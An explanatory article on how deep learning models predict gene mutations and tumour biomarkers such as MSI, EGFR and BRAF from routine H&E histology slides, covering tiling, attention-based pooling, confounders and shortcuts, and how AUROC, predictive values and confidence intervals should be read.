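# Predicting gene mutations and tumour biomarkers from routine histology images: what the models learn and how reliable the signal is

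## Tumour biomarkers and what a routine slide can show

Almost every cancer diagnosis depends on examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory preserves a piece of the tumour, cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, to make an H&E slide. A pathologist uses the slide to judge whether the tissue is cancer, what type it is and how aggressive it looks. Treatment also increasingly depends on the tumour's molecular features, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which separate laboratory tests identify. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained deep learning models (neural networks with many layers, which learn patterns from examples) to estimate the results of those tests from the H&E slide alone. The models work on a digital scan of the slide, called a whole-slide image. Because the scan can exceed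 100,000 pixels along each side, software first cuts it into small squares, called tiles.

### What the two dyes reveal

Hematoxylin stains structures such as the DNA in cell nuclei blue. Eosin stains the rest of the cell and most connective tissue pink or red. The contrast shows the size, shape and number of the nuclei, and which cells are dividing. At lower magnification, the slide shows whether the tumour cells form glands, solid sheets or loose strands. It also shows the stroma (the supporting tissue around them), pools of mucus, areas of dead tissue, and where immune cells have gathered.

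Hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the dyes used on routine slides, do not identify particular molecules. Hematoxylin colours DNA whatever its sequence, so a nucleus with a one-letter change in the gene TP53 stains like one without it, and viral genes inside a nucleus cannot be seen either. Eosin colours proteins in general and cannot pick out one receptor on the cell surface. A model that works from H&E therefore estimates the chance that a mutation, virus or protein is present from the look of the tissue, rather than measuring it directly. It can succeed only where the molecular feature causes a visible difference or is correlated with one.

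Some visible differences between slides come from staining and preservation rather than the tumour. Staining depends on factors such as dye quality, and *Semi-Supervised Nests of Melanocytes Segmentation Method Using Convolutional Autoencoders* notes that laboratories cannot fully standardise it. Routine diagnosis mostly uses tissue fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin wax. Freezing is quicker, but Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* that it leaves ice-crystal damage and swollen cells. A model trained on frozen sections may therefore do worse on routine slides.

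### Biomarkers and their reference tests

A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour that informs prognosis or treatment. In *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, Couture (2022) groups the biomarkers that models have predicted from slides into proteins, patterns of gene activity, DNA alterations, and viruses. Each biomarker has a reference laboratory test, whose result the model learns to predict.

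About 20% of lung adenocarcinomas (the most common gland-forming lung cancer) carry a mutation in EGFR, for which targeted drugs exist, and about half carry one in TP53. Sequencing finds such mutations by reading the DNA letter by letter. If the laboratory sequences enough of the genome, it can also calculate the tumour mutation burden by dividing the total number of mutations by the length of DNA read. The burden helps doctors decide who might benefit from immunotherapy.

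Microsatellite instability (MSI) results from faulty DNA repair. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a motif of one to six letters repeats many times. Cells tend to make errors when copying these repeats, and mismatch repair proteins normally correct them. When repair fails, small insertions and deletions build up across the genome. Sometimes the patient inherited the fault, a condition called Lynch syndrome, but more often the tumour has switched off the repair gene MLH1. Tumours with MSI respond unusually well to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release a brake on the patient's immune cells.

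Laboratories test for this failure in the tumour's proteins or its DNA. Immunohistochemistry uses dye-linked antibodies to show whether four repair proteins are present in the tissue. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies selected microsatellites to check whether their lengths have changed, and sequencing can check for such changes more broadly. The protein and DNA results usually agree, but some tumours lack a repair protein and still have stable microsatellites. Popa and colleagues argue that training a model on protein results is therefore a different task from training it on DNA results, and that some apparent errors may be disagreements between the assays.

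Immunohistochemistry is also the usual test for receptor proteins, such as HER2 and the oestrogen receptor in breast cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays* describes the test as slow, sensitive to how the laboratory handles the tissue, and dependent on a pathologist's subjective reading. To detect viruses, chiefly human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer and Epstein–Barr virus in stomach cancer, laboratories look for viral DNA or RNA. They can use PCR or in situ hybridisation, in which a labelled probe binds to the matching sequence in the tissue section.

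### The appeal of an estimate from the slide

All of these tests cost money, take time and use up tissue. The 2021 review *Evaluating Cancer-Related Biomarkers Based on Pathological Images* reported that a mutation-burden test usually costs more than a thousand dollars. *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images* (Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues, 2018) reported that extra antibody stains can delay a lung cancer diagnosis by up to 24 hours. A shortage of tissue can limit testing more than money or time does. Couture notes that each new marker tends to need its own slice, and a small biopsy may have no tissue left once the pathologist has examined it.

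In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved immunotherapy for solid tumours with MSI or deficient mismatch repair, and *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* reports a dramatic rise in testing afterwards. But Kather, Pearson and colleagues (2019) observed in *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer* that only large specialist centres tested every patient for MSI. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* that sequencing remains out of reach for many patients worldwide.

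An H&E slide, by contrast, already exists for nearly every patient. Coudray and colleagues needed two to two and a half minutes to scan one and about 20 seconds to process 500 tiles on a single graphics processor. The hospital still has to pay for a scanner and for somebody to maintain the software. Mistakes can also harm patients, since one whose MSI goes unnoticed may never be offered the drug most likely to work. The appeal of the slide-based estimate depends on its accuracy and on whether hospitals use it to choose patients for the molecular test or to replace that test.

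### Three routes from a molecular change to an image

Suppose a model predicts a biomarker well. There are three quite different ways in which it could be doing so.

The molecular change may alter the tissue itself, most clearly in MSI. A tumour that cannot repair its DNA makes many abnormal proteins, and immune cells recognise some of them as foreign. Pathologists knew the visible signs long before anyone trained a network on them: immune cells scattered among the tumour cells, dense clusters of immune cells around the tumour's edge, abundant mucus, and poorly organised sheets of tumour cells. The link is usually less familiar for single mutations. Coudray and colleagues cite laboratory work in which STK11 and TP53 affected cell shape and polarity (the orientation of a cell's parts), neither of which pathologists routinely assess.

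The change may instead occur alongside another change that alters the tissue. In colorectal cancer, the BRAF mutation V600E often occurs in tumours where chemical tags have silenced many genes. If MLH1 is one of those genes, the tumour develops MSI and the immune-rich appearance that comes with it. A model can then predict BRAF mutations well by recognising MSI. In a study of 1,912 patients, Gustav and colleagues trained one model to predict many alterations at once, and the mutations it predicted best were largely those that occur together with MSI. When they assessed tumours with and without MSI separately (stratified evaluation), the model distinguished mutated from unmutated tumours less well than in the whole group. It could still partly distinguish BRAF-mutated tumours among those without MSI, so it was probably not using MSI alone.

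A mutation or biomarker may also correlate with something non-biological, such as the hospital that supplied the slide. Many models in this field learned from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection of over 20,000 slide images from 24 tumour types, with matched molecular data. Hundreds of sites supplied the tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that HPV status in TCGA's head and neck cancers and TP53 status in its breast cancers differ between sites, and that a network can identify which site a slide came from with high accuracy. A model could therefore predict HPV partly by recognising the stain of a hospital that happened to send many HPV-positive cases. Howard and colleagues compare this to a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow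 in the background.

In the BRAF example, MSI is a confounder, meaning a variable associated with both the biomarker and the image. A model can use it to predict the biomarker without detecting the biomarker's own effect on tissue. The hospital can also be a confounder. A shortcut is a cue that works in the study data but isn't the biomarker's own effect on tissue, and may fail elsewhere.

The distinction matters most when a model is used at a new hospital. A prediction based on a direct effect on tissue should work at any hospital whose slides are good enough to show that effect, although patients' tumours also differ between places. A prediction based on related biology can stay accurate on average as long as the two changes keep occurring together, but it will consistently be wrong for patients who have one without the other. For BRAF, Popa and colleagues expect false positives in tumours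 that have MSI without the mutation, and false negatives in tumours that have the mutation without MSI. A prediction based on one hospital's stain is useless at a new hospital, or misleading if a similar stain there goes with the opposite result. A model can use all three routes at once, and its overall accuracy does not show how much it relies on each.

### How studies report accuracy

A model gives each patient a score, usually between 0 and 1. The most common measure of how good these scores are is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers shorten to AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

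AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. To act on a score, a clinic has to pick a threshold and call everything above it positive. Sensitivity is then the share of positive cases that the model calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it calls negative. A doctor reading a result needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the same share for negative calls. Both predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of patients in the group who have the biomarker. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a positive call is less likely to be correct when the biomarker is rarer.

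The choice of test patients also matters. It is easiest to hold out some patients from the collection used for training, but any hospital-specific cues will then appear in both the training and test data. External validation tests the finished model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data.

### The founding studies of 2018 and 2019

Before 2018 there was only scattered evidence that models could predict mutations from histology slides. One model, for example, predicted mutations in the gene SPOP from prostate cancer slides with an AUROC of about 0.71. Coudray and colleagues tried the approach on lung cancer, using 1,634 TCGA slides of frozen tissue cut into nearly a million tiles. They first trained an Inception v3 network to distinguish normal lung from the two main types of lung cancer. They then kept only the tiles that looked like adenocarcinoma and retrained the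 network to predict whether each of the ten most commonly mutated genes was mutated. They labelled each tile with its tumour's mutations and averaged the tile scores to get a score for the slide.

Mutations in six genes were predictable, with AUROCs from 0.733 for KRAS to 0.856 for STK11. The test set had only 62 slides, so the uncertainty is large. The AUROC for EGFR was 0.826, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.628 to 0.979, which ranges from a weak signal to a nearly perfect one. SETBP1, another of the six, is mutated in about 11% of the patients, so the test set probably had fewer than ten positive cases.

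Coudray and colleagues also tested the EGFR model on 63 slides from their own hospital in New York, where the AUROC fell to 0.687. They attributed the drop mainly to the switch from frozen to paraffin-embedded tissue. The reference test had also changed. The training labels came from sequencing, but for about two thirds of the new samples the EGFR result came from an antibody stain that detects only the two most common EGFR mutations. In the 22 samples with sequencing data, the AUROC was 0.750, with a confidence interval from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.966. These results are limited evidence that lung tissue carries some EGFR signal. The researchers did not identify which features the network used, so the study could not determine which of the three routes it had taken.

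MSI was an easier target for Kather and colleagues because pathologists already knew a lot about its appearance. They used one network to find tumour tissue and a second to score each tumour tile for MSI. Among TCGA patients held out from training, roughly 100 in each group, the AUROC was 0.81 for stomach cancer. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.84 on frozen sections and 0.77 on paraffin sections. In an external validation on 378 colorectal patients from a German study that recruited through more than 20 clinics, the AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.92. The lack of a drop is fairly strong evidence that the model had not merely memorised the look of slides from TCGA's hospitals. Regions with high MSI scores also overlapped with poorly organised, immune-rich parts of the tumour, which supports the same conclusion.

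The approach worked less well in Japan. A model trained on the mostly non-Asian TCGA patients reached an AUC of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.82) on 185 stomach cancer patients from Yokohama. Stomach cancer in Asian patients looks different under the microscope and progresses differently, and Kather and colleagues concluded that a model may not work beyond the cancer type and ethnicity it was trained on. MSI has still become one of the field's most developed targets. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.86.

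## How a model turns a slide into a biomarker prediction

Coudray and colleagues trained their lung cancer model on single tiles, each labelled with the mutation status of the whole tumour. Most later models use two networks. A large one, already trained on other slides, converts every tile into a list of numbers. A much smaller one combines those lists into a single score for the patient, and usually only this second network is trained to predict the biomarker. *From Whole-slide Image to Biomarker Prediction* (El Nahhas, van Treeck and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure step by step, using MSI in colorectal cancer as the example.

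### From the scan to the tiles

A scanner usually records a slide at 20× or 40× magnification, making each pixel about 0.5 or 0.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. El Nahhas and colleagues shrink the image to about 1.14 micrometres per pixel and cut it into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. *Regression-based Deep-Learning predicts molecular biomarkers from pathology slides* (2023) uses the same settings and gives the tile size as 256 micrometres along each edge. A 15 by 10 millimetre piece of tissue would fill about 2,300 tiles.

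At higher magnification, a tile with the same number of pixels shows more detail inside each nucleus but less of the surrounding tissue. Doubling the resolution also quadruples the number of tiles. Couture found no consensus on the best magnification and suggested that it may depend on the biomarker.

Much of a scan is blank glass. To remove it, the software uses an edge detector, an algorithm that marks abrupt changes in brightness, and discards tiles with almost no edges because they are either empty or out of focus. Pen marks and folded tissue are harder to catch this way because they have edges too. *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images* (2024) instead trains a network to separate usable tissue from folds, blur and background. Couture describes an EGFR model that performed poorly on TCGA slides until the researchers excluded about half of them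 because of artefacts.

Many pipelines then shift each tile's colours towards those of a reference image to reduce differences between laboratories. Some also discard tiles without tumour. El Nahhas and colleagues keep them and rely on the second network to learn which tiles are useful. In one comparison that Couture cites, models using only tumour tissue did best, but those using the whole slide were only slightly worse.

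### How an encoder describes a tile

The first network, the tile encoder, is now usually a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled slides. Its training task uses only the images, with no information about mutations or diagnoses. In one common method, the network receives different crops of the same image and learns to produce similar outputs for them. The trained encoder turns each tile into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Tiles that look alike get similar vectors, though a single number in the vector may not correspond to anything a pathologist could name.

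Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 tile encoders. The encoders produce vectors of 384 to 4,608 numbers per tile and were trained on collections of about 2,000 to 3.1 million slides. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026), in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, used an encoder that describes each tile with only 384 numbers. They cut the largest slide in a brain tumour collection into 31,469 tiles, so its roughly two billion pixels still became 12 million numbers.

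Earlier studies often used encoders trained on everyday photographs, which worked surprisingly well. In a study of breast cancer subtypes that Couture reviews, an encoder trained on photographs mostly matched one trained on histology, but the histology encoder was significantly better on slides from a scanner that had supplied no training images.

Developers usually freeze the encoder, so that training on the biomarker doesn't change it. They do this partly because a graphics processor can hold the vectors of a whole slide more easily than all its pixels. Freezing also reduces the computation each experiment needs. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) reports training 2,945 small models to compare 19 foundation models on 31 tasks.

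However, the second network can use only what the encoder records, which includes information unrelated to the tumour. Grisi and colleagues used a simple classifier based on the most similar tiles to identify which of two hospitals lymph node tiles came from, using only the tiles' vectors. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the groups) was 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the encoder. For distinguishing tumour from normal tissue, the range was 0.93 to 0.99.

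### One label for thousands of tiles

The slide is now a large set of vectors, but the patient has only one test result. Learning from one label for a whole set is called multiple instance learning (MIL). The set is called a bag, and each tile is called an instance.

Classical MIL assumes that every instance has a hidden label, 0 or 1, and that the bag is positive if at least one instance is. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write this as Y = max(y₁, …, y_K), where Y is the bag's label and y₁ to y_K are the labels of its K instances. This rule suits cancer detection in lymph nodes, where one tile of tumour makes the whole node positive.

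The assumption that each tile has its own true label suits mutations badly. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small tile can be ambiguous even to an expert. For example, a benign but abnormal growth in the bowel may look the same as an invasive cancer until more of the tissue is visible. It is doubtful whether such a tile has a true label. A mutation may also change the tumour, the tissue around it and the immune response together, so that the informative signal is their combination.

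Tiles can also be evidence against a biomarker, which the classical rule doesn't allow for. Hense and colleagues show a head and neck tumour that their model wrongly classified as HPV-negative. They traced evidence for the virus to the tumour's border, where immune cells were dense, and stronger evidence against it to the interior. Under the classical rule, one convincingly positive tile at the border would have been enough to classify the slide as positive. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that tiles have hidden labels and requires only that some function connects the whole bag to its label. Most current biomarker models fit this looser description, although the papers still call the method MIL.

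### Attention pooling with three tiles

The second network, or aggregator, has to reduce thousands of tile vectors to one slide vector. It could simply average them, but a few informative tiles might then disappear among thousands of others. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which the network learns the weights. If h₁ to h_K are the tile vectors and a₁ to a_K their attention weights, the slide vector z is:

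z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_Kh_K, where a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K = 1

To find the weights, a small network computes a raw score s_k for each tile k from that tile's vector. The tile's weight is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tiles. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1, so having 20,000 tiles instead of 200 doesn't by itself make a slide's vector larger.

Suppose that a slide has only three tiles and that the encoder describes each with two numbers. The values here are invented.

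| Tile | Tile vector h | Raw score s | exp(s) | Attention weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The first number of the slide vector is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.66. The same calculation for the second number gives 0.29, so the slide vector is (0.66, 0.29). A plain average would have been (0.40, 0.40), which hides how unusual tile A is.

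The last layer, called the prediction head, turns the slide vector into a score. Suppose it has learned to multiply the vector's first number by 3 and its second by −2, add the results and subtract 0.5. This gives 0.90, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts to a score of 0.71. The model then classifies the patient as positive if the threshold is 0.5, but negative if it is 0.8. The developer should choose the threshold using patients who are not part of the final test.

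Tile B lowers the score because the head multiplies the second number by −2. Attention pooling can therefore combine evidence for and against a biomarker, unlike the classical rule. The attention weights alone do not show whether a tile raised or lowered the score, which is one of several reasons for caution in using them to explain a prediction.

### Relations between tiles

In attention pooling, each tile's raw score depends only on that tile, and shuffling the tiles doesn't change the result. The model therefore can't distinguish immune cells next to the tumour from immune cells in a far corner of the slide unless a single tile contains both the cells and the tumour.

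Transformer aggregators compare tiles with one another before pooling them and adjust each tile's vector according to the other tiles on the slide. A patch of immune cells can therefore affect the prediction differently when mucus is also present. The basic form compares every tile with every tile, which takes 100 million comparisons for a slide with 10,000 tiles. Mamba aggregators need less computation because they process the tiles as a sequence and carry forward a running summary. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues explain that the computation then grows only in proportion to the number of tiles.

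Graph models represent the layout of the tissue. In one example from Couture, researchers detected the nuclei on breast cancer slides, grouped neighbouring nuclei into clusters and linked adjacent clusters. A network that passed information along these links predicted receptor status better than networks working on tiles. TITAN, the model presented in *Multimodal Whole Slide Foundation Model for Pathology* (Ding, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), instead preserves the layout by arranging the tile vectors in a grid that matches their positions in the tissue. It takes the distance between tiles into account when it relates them. This aggregator is pretrained too, on 335,645 slides, so a user can fit a simple classifier to the slide vectors it produces.

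It is not clear that the more elaborate aggregators predict mutations better, though one would expect relations between tiles to matter. In *nnMIL*, Luo, Xiang and colleagues (2025) compared seven existing aggregators with their own on 35 tasks, using four tile encoders. Their aggregator, a simplified attention model that ignores the spatial organisation of the tissue, ranked first overall. On nine molecular biomarkers, with the best encoder, it beat two established attention-based models by 3.3 to 4.1%. A transformer did slightly better on only one of the nine, aneuploidy (an abnormal number of chromosomes).

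Luo and colleagues were testing their own method, so the size of its lead calls for some caution. But they also changed how the network is trained, and older attention models improved when trained the same way. Most earlier methods adjusted the network after every slide because slides differ in their number of tiles. Luo and colleagues drew a fixed number of tiles from each slide, which let them process many slides between adjustments. Some of the published differences between aggregators may reflect how the networks were trained more than how they were designed.

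### Many biomarkers from one model

A model can also predict several biomarkers at once. *Fully transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology* (2023) describes a transformer that uses one or more class tokens, extra vectors that gather information from all the tiles, to make one or more predictions. A model can instead compute a single vector for the slide and pass it to a separate prediction head for each task. Luo and colleagues did this for colorectal cancer with four heads, covering tumour grade, molecular biomarkers and prognosis. Across all cohorts, their combined model performed better overall than the models they trained for single tasks.

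The shared layers learn from every label, which helps when the tasks depend on similar tissue features. Sharing layers also lets the model use a feature learned for MSI to predict BRAF. Gustav and colleagues examined this overlap with a model of this kind.

For biomarkers measured on a scale, such as mutation burden, developers can either split patients into high and low groups, which discards the differences within each group, or train the head to predict the value itself.

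### Where the training signal comes from

El Nahhas and colleagues trained their example MSI model on slides from 444 TCGA patients, with one label per patient and no other information about MSI. The model reached an AUROC of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94) on 105 patients from a different collection.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is −ln(score) for a positive patient and −ln(1 − score) for a negative one. The three-tile slide, with its score of 0.71, has a loss of 0.34 if the patient is positive and 1.24 if negative. An algorithm then adjusts the attention network and the prediction head slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over the training slides.

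The procedure does not specify which tissue feature to use. Suppose the first number in each tile vector rises with the density of immune cells. If positive patients tend to have more immune cells, training will increase the multiplier on that number. It would do the same for a number that tracked the tint of a hospital's stain, if that tint happened to be more common in positive cases. El Nahhas and colleagues therefore describe their method as associative, meaning it finds relationships between tissue and biomarker without establishing that one causes the other.

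Grisi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately creating a shortcut. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to separate benign from cancerous prostate biopsies, using slide vectors from four pretrained models. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied the association between hospital and diagnosis from none to perfect. The test set stayed balanced, so knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis there. Averaged over the whole range, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, depending on which model supplied the vectors. Cancer is conspicuous, so a classifier would probably rely more on the hospital cue when predicting a mutation with a faint visible effect.

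The same happens with real biological cues. Couture describes an attempt to predict homologous recombination deficiency, a DNA repair defect, in breast cancer. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers corrected for the tumours' molecular subtype, so the model had partly been predicting the subtype.

Proteins are a partial exception to the shortage of labels. Sequencing a ground-up piece of tumour does not show where its mutations are, but a laboratory can locate a protein by staining the same section, or the next one, with an antibody and aligning that image with the H&E slide. Pathologists in one study used this method to score individual tiles for breast cancer receptors.

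### When the label is wrong

A model learns to reproduce the reference test, including its mistakes. If the test gives the wrong result for five patients in every hundred at random, a flawless model would still appear wrong about those five. Random errors in the training labels also blur the pattern the model is meant to find. Systematic errors are worse, because the model can learn them. For example, a model trained on the antibody stain from Coudray and colleagues' New York test would learn that tumours with the rarer EGFR mutations are negative. Combining patients who had different assays also makes the labels inconsistent. Some HPV studies, for instance, use a stain for the protein p16, while others test for the virus itself.

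The label can also be right for the tumour as a whole but wrong for much of the slide. Some tumours carry a mutation in only some of their cells, so a positive label also covers unmutated areas. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Images through Self-Supervision Guided Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2023) describes this problem for breast cancer subtypes, where every tile was labelled with one subtype even if the tumour was mixed. The researchers chose the least mixed tumours for their labelled training data and for validation. This makes the labels more accurate, but it probably also makes the task easier than it would be with ordinary patients. Attention pooling works somewhat better on mixed tumours because it can give more weight to the mutated area, if that area looks different.

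It is hard to check whether a model has found the right area. *Deep learning‐based analysis of EGFR mutation prevalence in lung adenocarcinoma* compares the share of the tumour that a model marked as EGFR-mutated with the variant allele frequency, the share of DNA readings that contain the mutation. Normal cells in the sample lower that frequency, so agreement between the two is only indirect evidence. Sequencing individual cells would be a better test, but according to the study it is still too expensive and technically difficult on a large scale.

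Finally, the slide and the molecular test may come from different pieces of the tumour. Laboratories often divide a large specimen among several paraffin blocks, and *Breast Cancer Molecular Subtypes Prediction on Pathological Images with Discriminative Patch Selecting* (2022) notes that levels of the oestrogen receptor, progesterone receptor and HER2 often vary between blocks. If the laboratory tests one block and scans a section from another, a prediction that is correct for the scanned tissue could be counted as an error. The same paper suggests that pathologists could use slide predictions to choose which block to send for immunohistochemistry.

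## Rare biomarkers and weak correlations: what the accuracy figures mean

If one patient in ten has a mutation, a program that always predicts "no mutation" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the patients who have the mutation. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can therefore be high for a rare biomarker even when a model has learned nothing.

*Dictionary-based Pathology Mining with Hard-instance-assisted Classifier Debiasing for Genetic Biomarker Prediction* (Zhang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with nine others at predicting BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. The published scores for one experiment imply a test set of 120 TCGA slides, of which eight had the mutation. Always answering "no mutation" would have been 93% accurate, better than any of the ten methods. The new method was the most accurate of the ten, at 85.8%, but it detected only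 three of the eight mutations, while the least accurate method, at 67.5%, detected seven.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for any program that always gives the same answer, even if its accuracy is high. On slides from a second US collection, CPTAC, four of the ten methods had an accuracy of 85.7% but a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, evidently because they called every slide negative. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, so they did rank most mutated slides above most unmutated ones, but even the mutated slides scored too low to cross the threshold.

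### Predictive value depends on prevalence

AUROC avoids this problem because it compares one positive patient with one negative patient at a time. Adding more negative patients of the same kind creates more pairs but doesn't change the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, apart from chance variation. For the same reason, AUROC can't tell a doctor how far to trust a positive result. That depends on the positive predictive value (PPV):

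PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all patients who are true positives. The bottom line adds the false positives. Here is what happens to a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80:

| Prevalence | True positives per 10,000 patients | False positives per 10,000 patients | PPV | Negative predictive value |
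|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 1,400 | 66% | 94.9% |
| 3% | 270 | 1,940 | 12% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 1,994 | 1.3% | 99.96% |

The model is the same in every row. At 0.3% prevalence, about 74 of every 75 positive calls are wrong. The negative predictive value is 99.96%, but always answering "no" would already give 99.7%.

A model with a low PPV can still be useful. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that MSIntuit, a commercial tool for ruling out MSI in colorectal cancer, had a sensitivity of 0.96 to 0.98 and a specificity of 0.46 to 0.47 in 600 patients. If 15% of patients have MSI, about a quarter of its positive calls and about 99% of its negative calls are correct. A false positive does little harm, because the patient is only sent for the laboratory test that universal screening would have required anyway. A false negative is more serious, because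 a patient with MSI doesn't get that test.

Readers often can't do this calculation because papers leave out the numbers it requires. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* could not pool its studies with a formal statistical model because too few reported confidence intervals or counts of true and false calls.

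### What an AUROC of 0.70 means for one patient

It is hard to get a feel for the difference between an AUROC of 0.70 and one of 0.89. One way is to ask how far apart the scores of the two groups are. Suppose that the scores of positive and negative patients each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is then also normal, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which gives:

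gap between the group averages, in standard deviations = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The gap between the two groups is about 0.74 standard deviations at an AUROC of 0.70 and 1.73 at 0.89. The result also holds for scores that aren't normally distributed, provided that rescaling them without changing their order would make both groups normal, because AUROC depends only on that order.

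With a gap of 0.74, about 23% of patients without the biomarker score higher than the average patient who has it. With a gap of 1.73, about 4% do. Suppose a biomarker has 10% prevalence and a patient's score is exactly the average for positive patients. At an AUROC of 0.70, that score raises the patient's probability of having the biomarker from 10% to 13%. At an AUROC of 0.89, it raises the probability to 33%, so the patient is still more likely to be negative.

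A weak signal can be more useful for a group than for an individual patient. At an AUROC of 0.70 and 10% prevalence, testing the highest-scoring fifth of patients would find about 42% of the positives, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

Many current results are closer to the lower figure. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis*, Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues (2025) tested their method, EAGLE, and a dozen competitors on 31 tasks with external patients. EAGLE had the highest average AUROC, 0.742, equivalent to a gap of 0.92 standard deviations. They concluded that this might not be enough to replace standard clinical procedures. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* reports separately on seven tasks, including BRAF, EGFR and MSI, in which 7 to 15% of the training patients were positive. The best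 foundation model averaged 0.74 on these tasks.

### Precision–recall curves

Some papers also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. The AUPRC is the average PPV with the threshold set at each positive patient's score in turn. Random guessing gives an AUPRC close to the prevalence, rather than the 0.5 it gives for AUROC. Popa and colleagues cite an MSI model with an AUROC of 0.92 and an AUPRC of 0.68, so about a third of its positive calls were wrong, averaged over those thresholds.

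McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that, contrary to common belief, AUPRC is not generally a better measure than AUROC when positives are rare. Correcting a mistake between neighbours in the ranking improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but improves AUPRC more near the top. The choice should therefore depend on the use. A laboratory that can run only 50 tests cares about the top of the ranking, while a hospital that wants to rule out a mutation cares about the bottom, where AUPRC is least sensitive to mistakes.

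AUPRC can also favour groups with more positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the small change to the scores that most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group but, in the more realistic version of the simulation, got worse in the 1% group. A mutation model trained on several cancer types at once could have the same problem.

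### A handful of positive patients

All of these measures are estimates from a limited number of patients. For AUROC, a formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error (SE). If A is the AUROC, P the number of positive patients and N the number of negative ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 20 positive and 380 negative patients has a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. With 3,800 negatives, the standard error would still be about 0.06. If 80 of the original 400 patients had been positive, the standard error would have been about 0.03. The AUROC from a study of a rare mutation may therefore be much less precise than the total number of slides suggests.

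In the BRAF experiment with eight positives, a standard attention model had an AUROC of 0.684. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.461 to 0.876, which includes chance level, and the formula gives an interval of nearly the same width. The CPTAC test was even smaller. Its published figures are consistent with three mutated and 18 unmutated slides, which make only 54 pairs. The new method's AUROC of 0.944 corresponds to 51 correctly ranked pairs, one more than each of the next four methods, which had an AUROC of 0.926.

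### The best of many genes

When researchers test many biomarkers and highlight the best results, the reported accuracy is biased upwards. Suppose they test 300 genes, each mutated in 10 of 400 patients, and the slides contain no information about any of them. Each AUROC then varies around 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.09. About 16 of the 300 models would exceed 0.65 by chance, and the best would typically reach about 0.77.

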